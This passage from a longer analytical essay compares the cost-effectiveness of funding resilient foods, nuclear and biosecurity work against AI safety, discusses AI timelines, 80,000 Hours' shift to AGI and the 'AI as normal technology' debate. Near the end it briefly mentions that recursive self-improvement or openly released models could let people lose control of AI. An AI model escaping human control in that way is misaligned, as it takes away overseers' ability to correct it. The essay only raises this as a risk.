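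The comparison also depends on what counts as spending on resilient foods. Companies have spent at least tens of millions of dollars developing mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria for commercial reasons, work that a preparation programme would otherwise have had to pay for. If $30 million of that counts, the advantage of spending the next dollar on resilient foods falls from 400 times to about 13 times in the survey version.

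Bates (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"*, doubts that logarithmic returns apply to food at all. If the money pays for an invention, it buys nothing until the invention is complete. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that the programme consists of separate pieces of research, planning and piloting, some of them cheap. Their best example is making sure that national leaders would hear about these foods in a disaster, which costs very little and could save many lives even without better technology. This is a good reason to expect high returns at the start, but it doesn't show that returns follow a logarithmic curve all the way from $1 million to $100 million, as the 400-fold figure assumes.

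### Money and people in each field

Donors gave about $220 million to AI safety in 2025, the baseline for the model of future funding in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026). They are giving far more in 2026. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that Longview Philanthropy's running total for reducing AI risk rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, plans to give up to $100 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder and is more than doubling its donations. The OpenAI Foundation has also announced $130 million in grants, though not all of it goes to AI safety. Some grants pass through two funders and are counted twice in such figures, but a total near $1 billion for 2026 is plausible.

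About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research and 500 worked on governance and related areas. The count leaves out many academics and includes some staff who do other things. Even so, it is already more than twice the 500 people projected in the model by the time dangerous AI arrives.

The other fields are harder to compare because governments pay for much of the work. The entries below for those fields are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the government figure for nuclear policy is from 2021.

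| Field | Annual spending | People |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $220 million from donors in 2025, perhaps $1 billion in 2026 | About 1,100 in 2025 |
| Biosecurity | Billions from governments, mostly for natural disease; probably tens of millions from donors for the worst pandemics | Many thousands in public health; probably a few hundred on the worst pandemics |
| Nuclear policy | $2 billion from the US government for non-proliferation alone; probably tens of millions from donors | Thousands in governments and international agencies; probably hundreds in charities and universities |
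| Resilient foods | Under $1 million *in total* by 2022; probably a few million a year since | Probably a few dozen |

How neglected nuclear policy is therefore depends on whether government spending is counted. A donor who funds more of the work that inspectors and diplomats already do is adding to billions in existing spending. Independent research that governments won't pay for receives much less, and its funding shrank when the MacArthur Foundation left the field. Resilient foods are neglected whether or not government spending is counted.

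### Five years of benefit

Denkenberger and colleagues accept that AI would cut short the benefits of work on resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a disaster. The survey version partly allows for this, since the short end of its range is five years, but Sandberg's version doesn't, because its short end is 30 years.

Cutting the average useful life to five years divides the value of preparation by four in the survey version and by 15 in Sandberg's. The table applies this reduction to the published ratios, then updates three other inputs one at a time. It assumes that total spending on AI safety will reach $6 billion by the end of 2031, with about $1 billion a year added to past spending, and it uses Ord's 20% for the risk from AI once it arrives. A ratio above one means that a dollar does more good spent on resilient foods than on AI safety.

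| Change, added to those above it | Survey: next dollar | Survey: 100-millionth | Sandberg: next dollar | Sandberg: 100-millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 400 | 6 | 100 | 4 |
| Food preparation is useful for 5 years | 100 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.3 |
| AI safety spends $6 billion, not $3 billion | 200 | 3 | 13 | 0.5 |
| The risk from AI is 20%, not about 5% | 54 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Food has already had $10 million, not $1 million | 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

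After all four changes, the survey version still favours spending the next dollar on resilient foods, but no longer favours funding the whole $100 million programme. Sandberg's version favours AI safety throughout. Growth in AI safety spending strengthens the case for resilient foods, because it makes each additional dollar spent on AI safety less valuable, but a higher risk from AI more than offsets this effect.

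Delays would further weaken the case for resilient foods. If a project takes two years to produce results, it offers only three years of protection instead of five, and its ratio falls by another 40%. Short timelines therefore favour work that can be finished quickly, such as a briefing for disaster agencies, which could be ready in months, over a pilot factory, which might take years.

A five-year window changes the published confidence levels less than it changes the ratios. A rough recalculation, treating both results as lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), suggests that the chance that the 100-millionth dollar does more good in resilient foods than in AI safety falls from 84% to about 70% in the survey version, and from 93% to about 60% in Sandberg's. Food can do more good in most cases but less on average, because AI safety occasionally does enormous good, so a donor who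 wants to do the most good on average should use the ratios.

The estimated harm from nuclear war matters more than the time horizon. The survey's respondents thought a full-scale nuclear war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 42%, while Ord estimates 2%. Using his figure and ignoring the smaller shortfalls divides the survey version's result by more than 50, even if preparation stays useful for 20 years. The 100-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods is then worth about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AI safety research.

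The benefit attributed to smaller shortfalls is especially doubtful. It makes up more than half of the total in the survey version, because respondents thought that suddenly losing 10% of the world's food would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 13%. One of the survey's examples of such a disaster was the eruption behind the "year without a summer" in 1816, which brought famine and riots. It is hard to argue that this reduced humanity's long-term potential by anything close to 13%. A similar shock could do more lasting harm today, because societies are more closely connected and several have nuclear weapons. Still, Sandberg's estimate of 0.03% seems much closer to the historical evidence.

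### The reviews and the authors' own field

Bates was one of three experts who reviewed the study for The Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research. The three gave it overall ratings of 40, 65 and 80 out of 100.

Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave the lowest rating, although he doubted he would ever again read a paper as potentially important to global priorities. One of his main complaints was about the survey, which ALLFED sent to 32 researchers. Eight replied, of whom four were affiliated with ALLFED and two had co-written the study. He regarded Sandberg's version as another survey with a single respondent, so agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that either is right.

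He also called it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent around 40% of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The programme would have to spread the knowledge, find raw materials and keep food moving through a ruined transport system. If the true cost were ten times higher, the survey version's average advantage would fall from a factor of 20 to a factor of two, even without changing the AI timeline.

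He also objected that some companies might develop resilient foods without donors, since they could make large profits if the foods were cheap enough to feed poor people when prices rose. This is more plausible for the smaller shortfalls, which could happen in an otherwise working economy, than for a nuclear war. Bates concluded that donors would need more evidence than this one study before moving money from AI safety to resilient foods.

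Anca Hanea, who builds probabilistic models and gave the rating of 80, found the work clear but noted that nobody had tested whether a different model structure would change the answer. This omission matters most for the AI part of the model. Denkenberger and colleagues varied the food inputs and found that three had to be pessimistic at once to reverse the survey version's result for the next dollar, and five to reverse the result of Sandberg's version. They did not vary the AI inputs, but if doubling AI safety work averted 10% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%, every ratio above would fall by about two-thirds.

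Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, rated the paper 65 and considered its authors' conflict of interest. Three of the four were associated with ALLFED, which could gain financially if donors followed their advice. Janzwood thought such self-advocacy was common and partly unavoidable, because the people who know a subject best usually work in it, and he was satisfied that the authors had disclosed the link. He himself disclosed that Sandberg was a friend and former colleague. Two of the four authors have also published on AI safety.

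Disclosure helps readers judge the result but doesn't correct the inputs. As a simple check, Bates suggested running the model again without the answers from ALLFED's researchers. With only four answers left, the result would be very uncertain, so a new survey of people outside the field would be better.

In their response, the authors accepted that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They said that Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs before choosing his own. They also noted that the survey version covers only accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, so including deliberate attacks and wars with China would make resilient foods more valuable. They wrote that they wanted to attract new money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety.

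They added that their median estimate made resilient foods about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the last dollar Open Philanthropy expected to spend. An advantage that large is reason to doubt the inputs. *Speedrun*, a quick study of pilots for scaling up these foods, estimated very roughly that it would cost $260 million to cut existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The survey version's average inputs imply a cost of about $200,000 for a similar gain, and the AI half of the model implies nearly $60 million. *Speedrun* still considered the pilots probably worth doing, but on its central estimate, spending on AI safety would reduce existential risk more per dollar.

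### Whether AI safety is still too small

A supporter of AI work can accept diminishing returns and still reply that even a billion dollars a year is tiny compared with what is at stake. Denkenberger and colleagues largely agree. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, makes a similar comparison for solar storms, cyberattacks and other threats to electricity. It calls AI safety more important overall and says it should receive more money in total.

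The reply is a good argument for a larger AI safety budget, but it doesn't show where the next dollar should go. *k* already includes the stakes. A field can be badly underfunded while a less important one is even further below the amount it should have.

The formula *k*/*S* also gives the best division of money. Moving a dollar to the field where it does more good raises the total, so the best division makes *k*/*S* equal in both fields, which means each field's spending should be proportional to its *k*. With a five-year window, a 20% risk from AI and $6 billion for AI safety, resilient foods should have received a total of about $50 million to $80 million by the end of the window in the survey version (roughly 1% of the AI total), and about $4 million to $14 million in Sandberg's (roughly 0.1% to 0.2%).

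These amounts are small for AI safety but large for resilient foods. With the survey version's inputs, resilient foods need several times the funding they have probably received. With Sandberg's inputs, they may already have received enough, at least for a longtermist who is confident that AI will arrive within five years. A donor who gives the two versions equal weight would still have reason to fund the cheapest preparations, since a few million dollars would barely affect AI safety.

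AI safety may also receive money faster than it can use it. In Chuzeville's base scenario, annual funding jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, when the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can sell large shareholdings, but the field can spend only $0.92 billion well that year. This is one person's rough model, and both sales could come later or not at all. If something like this happened, experienced people would be scarcer than money. A donor could then give $50 million to resilient foods with almost no effect on AI safety, while a talented engineer who chose food over AI might be much harder to replace.

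## 80,000 Hours' turn to AI and the case for hedging

If experienced people are scarcer than money, career advisers have a good deal of influence over which risks get attention. 80,000 Hours, the career advice charity, had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it also published research on other problems, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and helped people find jobs in those fields. In March 2025 it announced it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI.

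### What the organisation decided

80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains the decision mainly by timing. The staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AI were not yet in place, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them. The staff concluded that most of the very best ways to have an impact with a career now involve AGI, though they didn't think everyone should work on it. They were claiming that work on AGI outweighs other work, and did not argue that nuclear or pandemic work had lost its value.

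The organisation stopped almost all research into careers unrelated to AI, and told readers not to expect new articles on such topics for the foreseeable future. It kept its old articles and podcasts online, though it might promote them less. It also kept listing jobs unrelated to AI, but with a higher bar for including them. It cut research more than job listings because a researcher writing about nuclear policy can't write about AI at the same time, while adding a biosecurity vacancy to a job board barely slows the search for AI vacancies.

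The new strategy still includes some work on other risks. Staff now judge work by how much it would help AI go better, rather than by how closely it relates to AI, so advice on preventing AI-assisted pandemics qualifies.

80,000 Hours admitted that the areas it was leaving "will be more neglected" and suggested that someone else could start a careers organisation for biosecurity or nuclear security. Three months later it revised its ranking of the world's problems. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that 80,000 Hours moved nuclear weapons into the entry on great power conflict and added an entry near the top on the use of AI to seize power. The same post calls the focus on AI "a significant bet" and accepts that AI might plateau, in which case factory farming or global health might be more promising.

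### A later date for AGI

Until January 2026 the strategy page said that companies could plausibly develop AGI "by 2030". It now says "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explains that it still considers AGI by 2030 plausible but thinks it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and that it gives neither period a probability above 50%.

This ranking doesn't include probabilities. It would fit someone who gives 25% to the years before 2030, 35% to 2030–2035 and 40% to later dates, or someone who gives 40%, 45% and 15%. Both think AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2030, if it arrives at all, but the first person has much more reason to hedge.

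80,000 Hours did not change its strategy, which is defensible because AI work could still outweigh everything else if AGI were ten years away. But the new AGI date matters for anyone who dropped slow projects because of the old one. A project that takes four years to start working provides one year of benefit in a five-year window and six years in a ten-year window.

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. An organisation that redesigned its programmes after each such revision would have changed direction twice within a year.

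### Nuclear and biosecurity specialists when AI is near

One reader who objected to the new strategy argued from the same timeline. If transformative AI is only five years away, the reader wrote, people who have spent their careers reducing nuclear risk need to do their most effective work now, even if they don't believe the forecasts. Biosecurity experts, on the reader's view, likewise need to be building protection against pandemics. The reader wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under a separate name and keep the original organisation, whose reputation and audience had taken thirteen years to build.

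80,000 Hours replied that it mostly agreed. It said that nuclear and biological risks remained very important, that it had updated its material on both the year before, and that work on them fit its new strategy if it made a world with fast-improving AI safer. It added that specialists would benefit from knowing how short AI timelines could affect their plans. It had considered creating a separate AI website and might still do so, but it had to decide how to use its existing staff and website.

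The two sides were partly talking about different people, since the objection is about existing specialists and a careers organisation has most influence over people who haven't specialised yet. Someone who began a degree in nuclear policy in 2025 might not be advising governments until the early 2030s. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, she will be too late to help, but a diplomat who already knows her Chinese counterparts may be more useful than ever. Short timelines are therefore a much better reason to stop recruiting beginners into nuclear policy than to let its experts leave. Beginners in AI governance also need time to become useful, although they may need less of it because the field is younger.

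Biosecurity may be able to use newcomers faster. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that the field is in, or about to enter, a transitional period when work on it is unusually valuable, and that building several layers of defence is feasible but severely neglected. Some of that work suits people who already have a relevant skill, such as a logistics manager who could help build a respirator stockpile without training in virology.

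The weakest part of the organisation's reply was its claim that people who doubt short timelines could still use its old material. Careers advice goes out of date. For example, anything written about nuclear policy in 2024 predates the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, so a specialist would have to look elsewhere for current advice.

### What uncertainty does to expected value

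Suppose there is a 60% chance of a long timeline, in which work on other risks keeps all its value, and a 40% chance of a short one, in which it keeps a fifth. Its expected value is then

0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 20% = 68%

of what it would be if AI never came. The table varies both assumptions.

| Chance of a short timeline | Work keeps nothing if AI comes soon | Work keeps a fifth | Work keeps half |
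|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 40% | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% | 55% |

Someone could conclude that work on other existential risks is almost worthless only if they were nearly certain that AI timelines are short and also thought the work would achieve nothing in that case. The second belief is hard to defend for anything that helps quickly, such as a hotline or a stockpile.

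A fall to 68% is also a fairly mild discount. A donor should switch from a nuclear project to the best available AI project only if the nuclear project was originally less than about 1.5 times as good.

But the calculation doesn't show that anyone should hedge. A donor with one small grant who wants to do the most good on average should give all of it to the better project, even if the other is nearly as good. In the 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says it is a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that maximises impact, or to treat ignorance about AI as a reason to carry on as usual. Hedging is worthwhile only if it does more good than the alternative, and for a community it often will, because of diminishing returns.

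### Why a community should diversify

Imagine that everyone working on existential risk has to choose between plans that pay off if AI comes soon and plans that pay off if it comes late. Let *p* be the chance that it comes soon. Let *L* be the leverage of the short-timeline plans, meaning how many times more good the same effort does on them if AI comes soon than it does on the long-timeline plans if AI comes late. If every doubling of effort on a plan does the same amount of good, the best share of effort for the short-timeline plans is

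*pL* / (*pL* + 1 − *p*).

With a 40% chance of a short timeline, the formula gives these shares.

| Leverage of short-timeline plans (*L*) | Share for short-timeline plans | Share for long-timeline plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 87% | 13% |

Even if work aimed at short timelines has ten times the leverage, the formula assigns about an eighth of the effort to long timelines. It is somewhat biased towards diversification, because some projects achieve nothing until they are complete, as Bates objected about resilient foods.

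The same reasoning implies that a single organisation should specialise. If the best share of the community's effort for short-timeline plans is 67% and the current share is 50%, the next small organisation should work entirely on short timelines. If the current share is already 90%, that organisation should work entirely on long ones. Dividing its attention between the two would also have drawbacks of its own. Ord likewise argues in his essay for Forethought that uncertainty about timelines matters even more for the community's whole range of work than for one person's plans.

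He keeps *p* well away from zero and one because well-informed people disagree. To be confident in a narrow range of dates, a forecaster has to assume that equally capable colleagues who disagree are almost never right, when they will be right about half the time. Ord applies this to his own forecast. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but he told Wiblin that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

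80,000 Hours could therefore be right to specialise even if it would be a mistake for the whole community to do the same. There is a real risk that the community will follow, because everyone reads the same forecasts at the same time and nobody is in charge of how people are divided among the fields. 80,000 Hours said it published its strategy partly so that others could take it into account. It is also one of the main routes into this kind of work, so its decision alone may noticeably change how many people enter each field.

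### The cost of changing back

A bet on short timelines is less risky if people can undo it. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that switching from short-timeline plans to long-timeline ones is easier than the reverse. If transformative AI arrives late, people have time to make a new plan, but someone who learns in 2029 that it is a year away has very little. This favours starting with the short-timeline plans.

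Delaney also points out that some long-timeline work, such as building a community, is an exception because its steps must happen in order over many years and can't be rushed at the end. Expertise in nuclear policy is similar. A funder who leaves the field in 2026 and returns in 2031 can restore her budget immediately, but she can't hire people with five years of recent experience if nobody employed them in the meantime.

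She could keep a small team as insurance. Suppose this would cost $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years, and there is a 60% chance that by then AI will not have arrived and she will want the programme back. If we ignore whatever the team achieves in the meantime, keeping it is worthwhile if starting again from nothing would cost at least $17 million more than expanding the team. These figures are invented, but the answer will vary by field, because a network of officials who trust each other costs much more to rebuild than a website.

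The commenter untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to its broader focus under certain conditions, such as investment in AI falling below a stated amount or models failing a stated benchmark by 2030. The organisation had said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach. A public commitment would have been more useful to people in other fields, who could then judge how long they would have to manage without 80,000 Hours. Choosing a suitable test is hard, since AI systems have repeatedly passed benchmarks without changing the world as much as people expected.

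### The case for betting on short timelines

Many people who accept this uncertainty still think most effort should go into preparing for short timelines. One reader of Ord's essay for Forethought agreed with much of it but thought most people should plan for AI arriving soon, because early arrival is more dangerous, fewer people are preparing for it, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's.

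Delaney explains that if AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives early, the typical catastrophe might happen in a world where AI arrives earlier than in 80% of possible scenarios. Someone who mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should then prepare for unusually early AI, even if she expects it later.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, adds that others will work on the scenarios in which transformative AI arrives later. *Timelines to what* reports his argument that a longer wait would lead many more people, including world leaders, to turn to the problem and would give existing projects time to succeed. One person's effort therefore matters most if there is little time. But Greenblatt does not think that most of the important decisions will come soon. He put roughly 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20%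 in 2033–2036 and 40% later, which places about 60% after 2032.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that leverage is greater when time is short. With more time, people can build up more resources before the critical period and understand the problem better before spending them. Delaney makes the related point that many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. The Forethought piece is a rough research note, and it does not claim that leverage is greater on long timelines. It leaves the value of *L* uncertain, and perhaps even whether *L* is above one.

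All of these arguments concern work on AI, and the claim about neglect doesn't apply to other risks. World leaders will probably pay more attention to AI as it improves, but there is no similar reason to expect many new people to enter nuclear policy. If AI keeps attracting the same donors and graduates, and transformative AI still hasn't arrived by 2040, there could be fewer nuclear experts then than there are today. Governments will still employ inspectors and diplomats, so the shortage would be mainly in independent research and unofficial diplomacy.

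The argument from danger applies better to nuclear work. If a race to build AI makes war more likely, short timelines are a reason to do nuclear work that produces results quickly. A nuclear funder can follow the advice to bet on short timelines without leaving the field, by funding crisis communications instead of a twenty-year disarmament campaign.

### What funders have done since 2025

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has acted on shorter timelines without cutting biosecurity funding. Emily Oehlsen, who leads its work in both areas, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million in 2026 when she wrote. AI grants grew at a similar rate, so biosecurity's share of the combined total stayed between about 13% and 16%.

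One reason is that the funder thinks AI makes pandemics more dangerous. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists viruses engineered with AI tools among the threats that may become some of the biggest risks to humanity. Nuclear risk, however, is not among the growing programmes that Oehlsen mentions.

She says that her own timelines have shortened, but that most of the work is worth doing even if those timelines are wrong. One team, which Claire Zabel set up in 2025, plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject and, in Oehlsen's words, "hedge across different possible timelines". The organisation therefore diversifies while its teams specialise, as the earlier formula suggests a community should, but within one very large funder.

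Staff time limits Coefficient Giving more than money does. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff responded to shorter timelines by spending more effort on getting missing projects started, and had to close an open call for proposals to free up time. 80,000 Hours faced a similar choice with its articles. A funder short of staff time can increase its biosecurity budget more easily than it can find people to spend it well.

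Coefficient Giving is also paying for research on how short timelines should affect its other priorities. It expects to spend $10–30 million on projects about global health in a world transformed by AI, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). One suggested topic is how funding priorities and methods for estimating cost-effectiveness may need to change.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, still runs a nuclear programme alongside its AI programme. It began 2026 with four grantmakers for nuclear and six for AI. Its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* focuses particularly on how AI affects nuclear stability, but also supports arms control research and unofficial talks between major powers.

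Founders Pledge has kept a wide range too. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* starts from the view that advanced AI is "arriving sooner than expected", yet it covers nuclear war, biosecurity and experimental projects as well as AI. The belief connecting them is that great powers must cooperate for the world to handle any new technology safely. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* lists ten grants totalling $1.67 million. About 40% of the money went to mainly nuclear projects, and the rest went to work on AI or on its overlap with biosecurity and arms control, including $100,000 to add AI to a course for arms control negotiators.

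The charity also lets donors hedge between spending sooner and later. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is meant to spend money soon, while its Patient Philanthropy Fund invests money that it may hold for decades. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks* suggests that donors split their gifts between the two according to their views on timing. But even the faster fund granted only a fifth of what it received in 2025, partly because much of the money arrived late in the year. Oehlsen favours giving sooner, arguing that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

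Longview and Founders Pledge also helped start the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, through which several funders jointly support projects. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026), the consortium's first call attracted nearly 500 applications, and the members funded 12 of them with $5.44 million. None of the 12 project titles mentions AI. Longview Philanthropy puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. These funders evidently don't think short timelines have made nuclear work pointless, but they are putting far less money into it than others are putting into AI.

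### Why MacArthur left

As far as the published explanations show, AI played no part in the biggest recent loss to nuclear philanthropy. At the end of 2020, nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT, the MacArthur Foundation decided to end its nuclear grants. The nuclear programme was one of the foundation's "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited commitments with a review halfway through. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the goal was to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate stockpiles of it by 2025. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater write in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that the foundation "did not see a line of sight" to achieving its goals in time.

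An executive at one of its largest grantees also pointed to changes inside the foundation. A new president was reviewing its priorities, the head of the nuclear programme had left, and the board was more interested in climate and social justice. She said the foundation never explained why it dropped the whole field instead of choosing a more achievable goal.

A donor who expects transformative AI within five years could make a similar mistake. Few people think that anyone could eliminate the world's stocks of weapons-usable material by 2031. This is a reason to reject that goal, but not much of a reason to reject a hotline or research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started.

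MacArthur tried to leave carefully, spending about $30 million more over three years, partly to keep important organisations going. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* found that many of these organisations made progress in securing new funding, but also that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment", when nuclear dangers were rising. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security faced the most acute difficulties of the fields MacArthur was leaving, because it had so few other funders.

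Other funders have been slow to replace MacArthur's money. MacArthur gave just over $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. The consortium's first joint round, five years after MacArthur's decision, came to about a third of that annual figure, though its members also make other nuclear grants.

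## A slow, uneven or deliberately delayed AI transition

Nuclear danger could last for decades after AI companies build very capable systems, because hospitals, ministries and armies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. The best-known argument for a slow transition is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI's effects might match those of the industrial revolutions, which would make it transformative AI however long the change took.

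### Why the change could take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications, and adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use them. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the later stages. If a model designs an excellent vaccine against an unfamiliar virus, a manufacturer still has to make it reliably, and regulators, hospitals and patients still have to accept it.

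Electricity followed this pattern. Its benefits took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

AI seems to be spreading slowly too, at least where mistakes are costly. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. There are good reasons for this caution. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Ordinary office use can also be smaller than the number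 of users suggests. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

If AI took 40 years to end the danger of nuclear war, the chance of such a war in the meantime would be 18% at Aldred's hazard rate, compared with 2.5% if it took five years.

The obvious objection is that advanced AI, unlike electricity, might be able to redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, and that societies won't allow rapid experiments on patients or economies. They contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because each round of learning had to be safe on real roads. This reply is convincing for hospitals and nuclear forces, but less so for a new company with few human employees and no old habits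 to change.

### How the two sides read 2026

The economy still looked fairly ordinary in the spring of 2026. In the newsletter that shares their essay's name, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs. GDP growth was average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

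These figures are weak evidence about which side is right, because someone who expects AI to automate AI research first, and everything else soon afterwards, would also have expected an ordinary economy in 2026.

The disagreement is clearer over AI research itself. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the effective workforce of each leading American AI company to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, and AI systems to make up nearly all of it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* agrees that models will become central to building their successors, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition.

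Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own AI development its systems had automated, with the highest level of automation still at zero. Narayanan disagreed with readers who took the chart as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion, mainly because of what had happened in software engineering. Many teams had AI writing nearly all their code, but they still needed engineers and released software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were better off. He expects something similar in research, where people will hand over whatever they can specify as a task and remain the bottleneck for the work between tasks.

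The software example is decent evidence that automating tasks needn't transform an industry within a year. Narayanan accepts that it can't show what would happen if people stopped being the bottleneck. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. The prediction that the transition will take decades therefore assumes no such discontinuity, and someone who sees a 30% chance of one in the next few years can be at most 70% confident in a slow transition. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might also make people more likely to lose control of AI.

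It is also hard to say what would prove the slow view wrong. In September 2025 the newsletter AI as Normal Technology told readers won over by GPT-5's disappointing release that they might not have understood the argument. That is fair, because one model reveals little about adoption, but an impressive model wouldn't count against the argument either. The original essay does predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions are about ability, so they could fail even if adoption stayed slow. A better test would be how quickly organisations give AI control over decisions with serious consequences.

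*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People who work on preventing nuclear war or pandemics should take that warning seriously, because a slow transition would also protect the value of their careers.

### Misuse doesn't wait for adoption

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal. He is much more worried about its dangers than about its effect on jobs, and evidence of slow adoption gives little reassurance about those dangers. Defenders often have to reorganise a large institution before they can use AI, but attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, can use it to cause harm without doing so.

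A slow transition is particularly dangerous when it comes to pandemics, because attackers could stay ahead of defenders for decades. If the annual chance of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people rose to 1.5% and stayed there for 40 years, the chance of at least one would be 45%.

Kapoor and Narayanan favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from attacks and accidents. They would rather screen orders for dangerous biological materials than rely on AI models to refuse requests, and they write in their original essay that governments have long been thought to underinvest in preventing pandemics. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or countries. Such restrictions partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and rival states can match the leading systems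 within months.

They accept that one of their proposals, openly releasing powerful models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Open release would also let attackers run those models without filters, so anyone who adopts this policy has even more reason to pay for physical defences against pandemics.

The essay says much less about nuclear war, because it leaves out military AI. But it calls nuclear war a real danger and catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" one, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Its example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. No similar observation could show today whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade.

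The distinction helps decide what to study, but it doesn't show that misalignment deserves less money. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike would have justified some preparation even though astronomers expected to know more soon. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count. This is a serious criticism of the 20% used in the calculations above, and it applies to some extent to nuclear war, where published estimates also differ widely.

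If this view of AI is right, then nuclear war, engineered pandemics and most climate damage would remain unsolved problems for decades. Only the analysis of volcanoes and asteroids might become cheap early.

### A transition that reaches some risks first

Rethink Priorities suggests thinking of the AI transition as many events spread over time and place rather than one. AI might speed up vaccine design in 2030 yet leave nuclear arsenals largely unchanged in 2050. Countries would also differ, since some are much better than others at spreading new technology through their economies.

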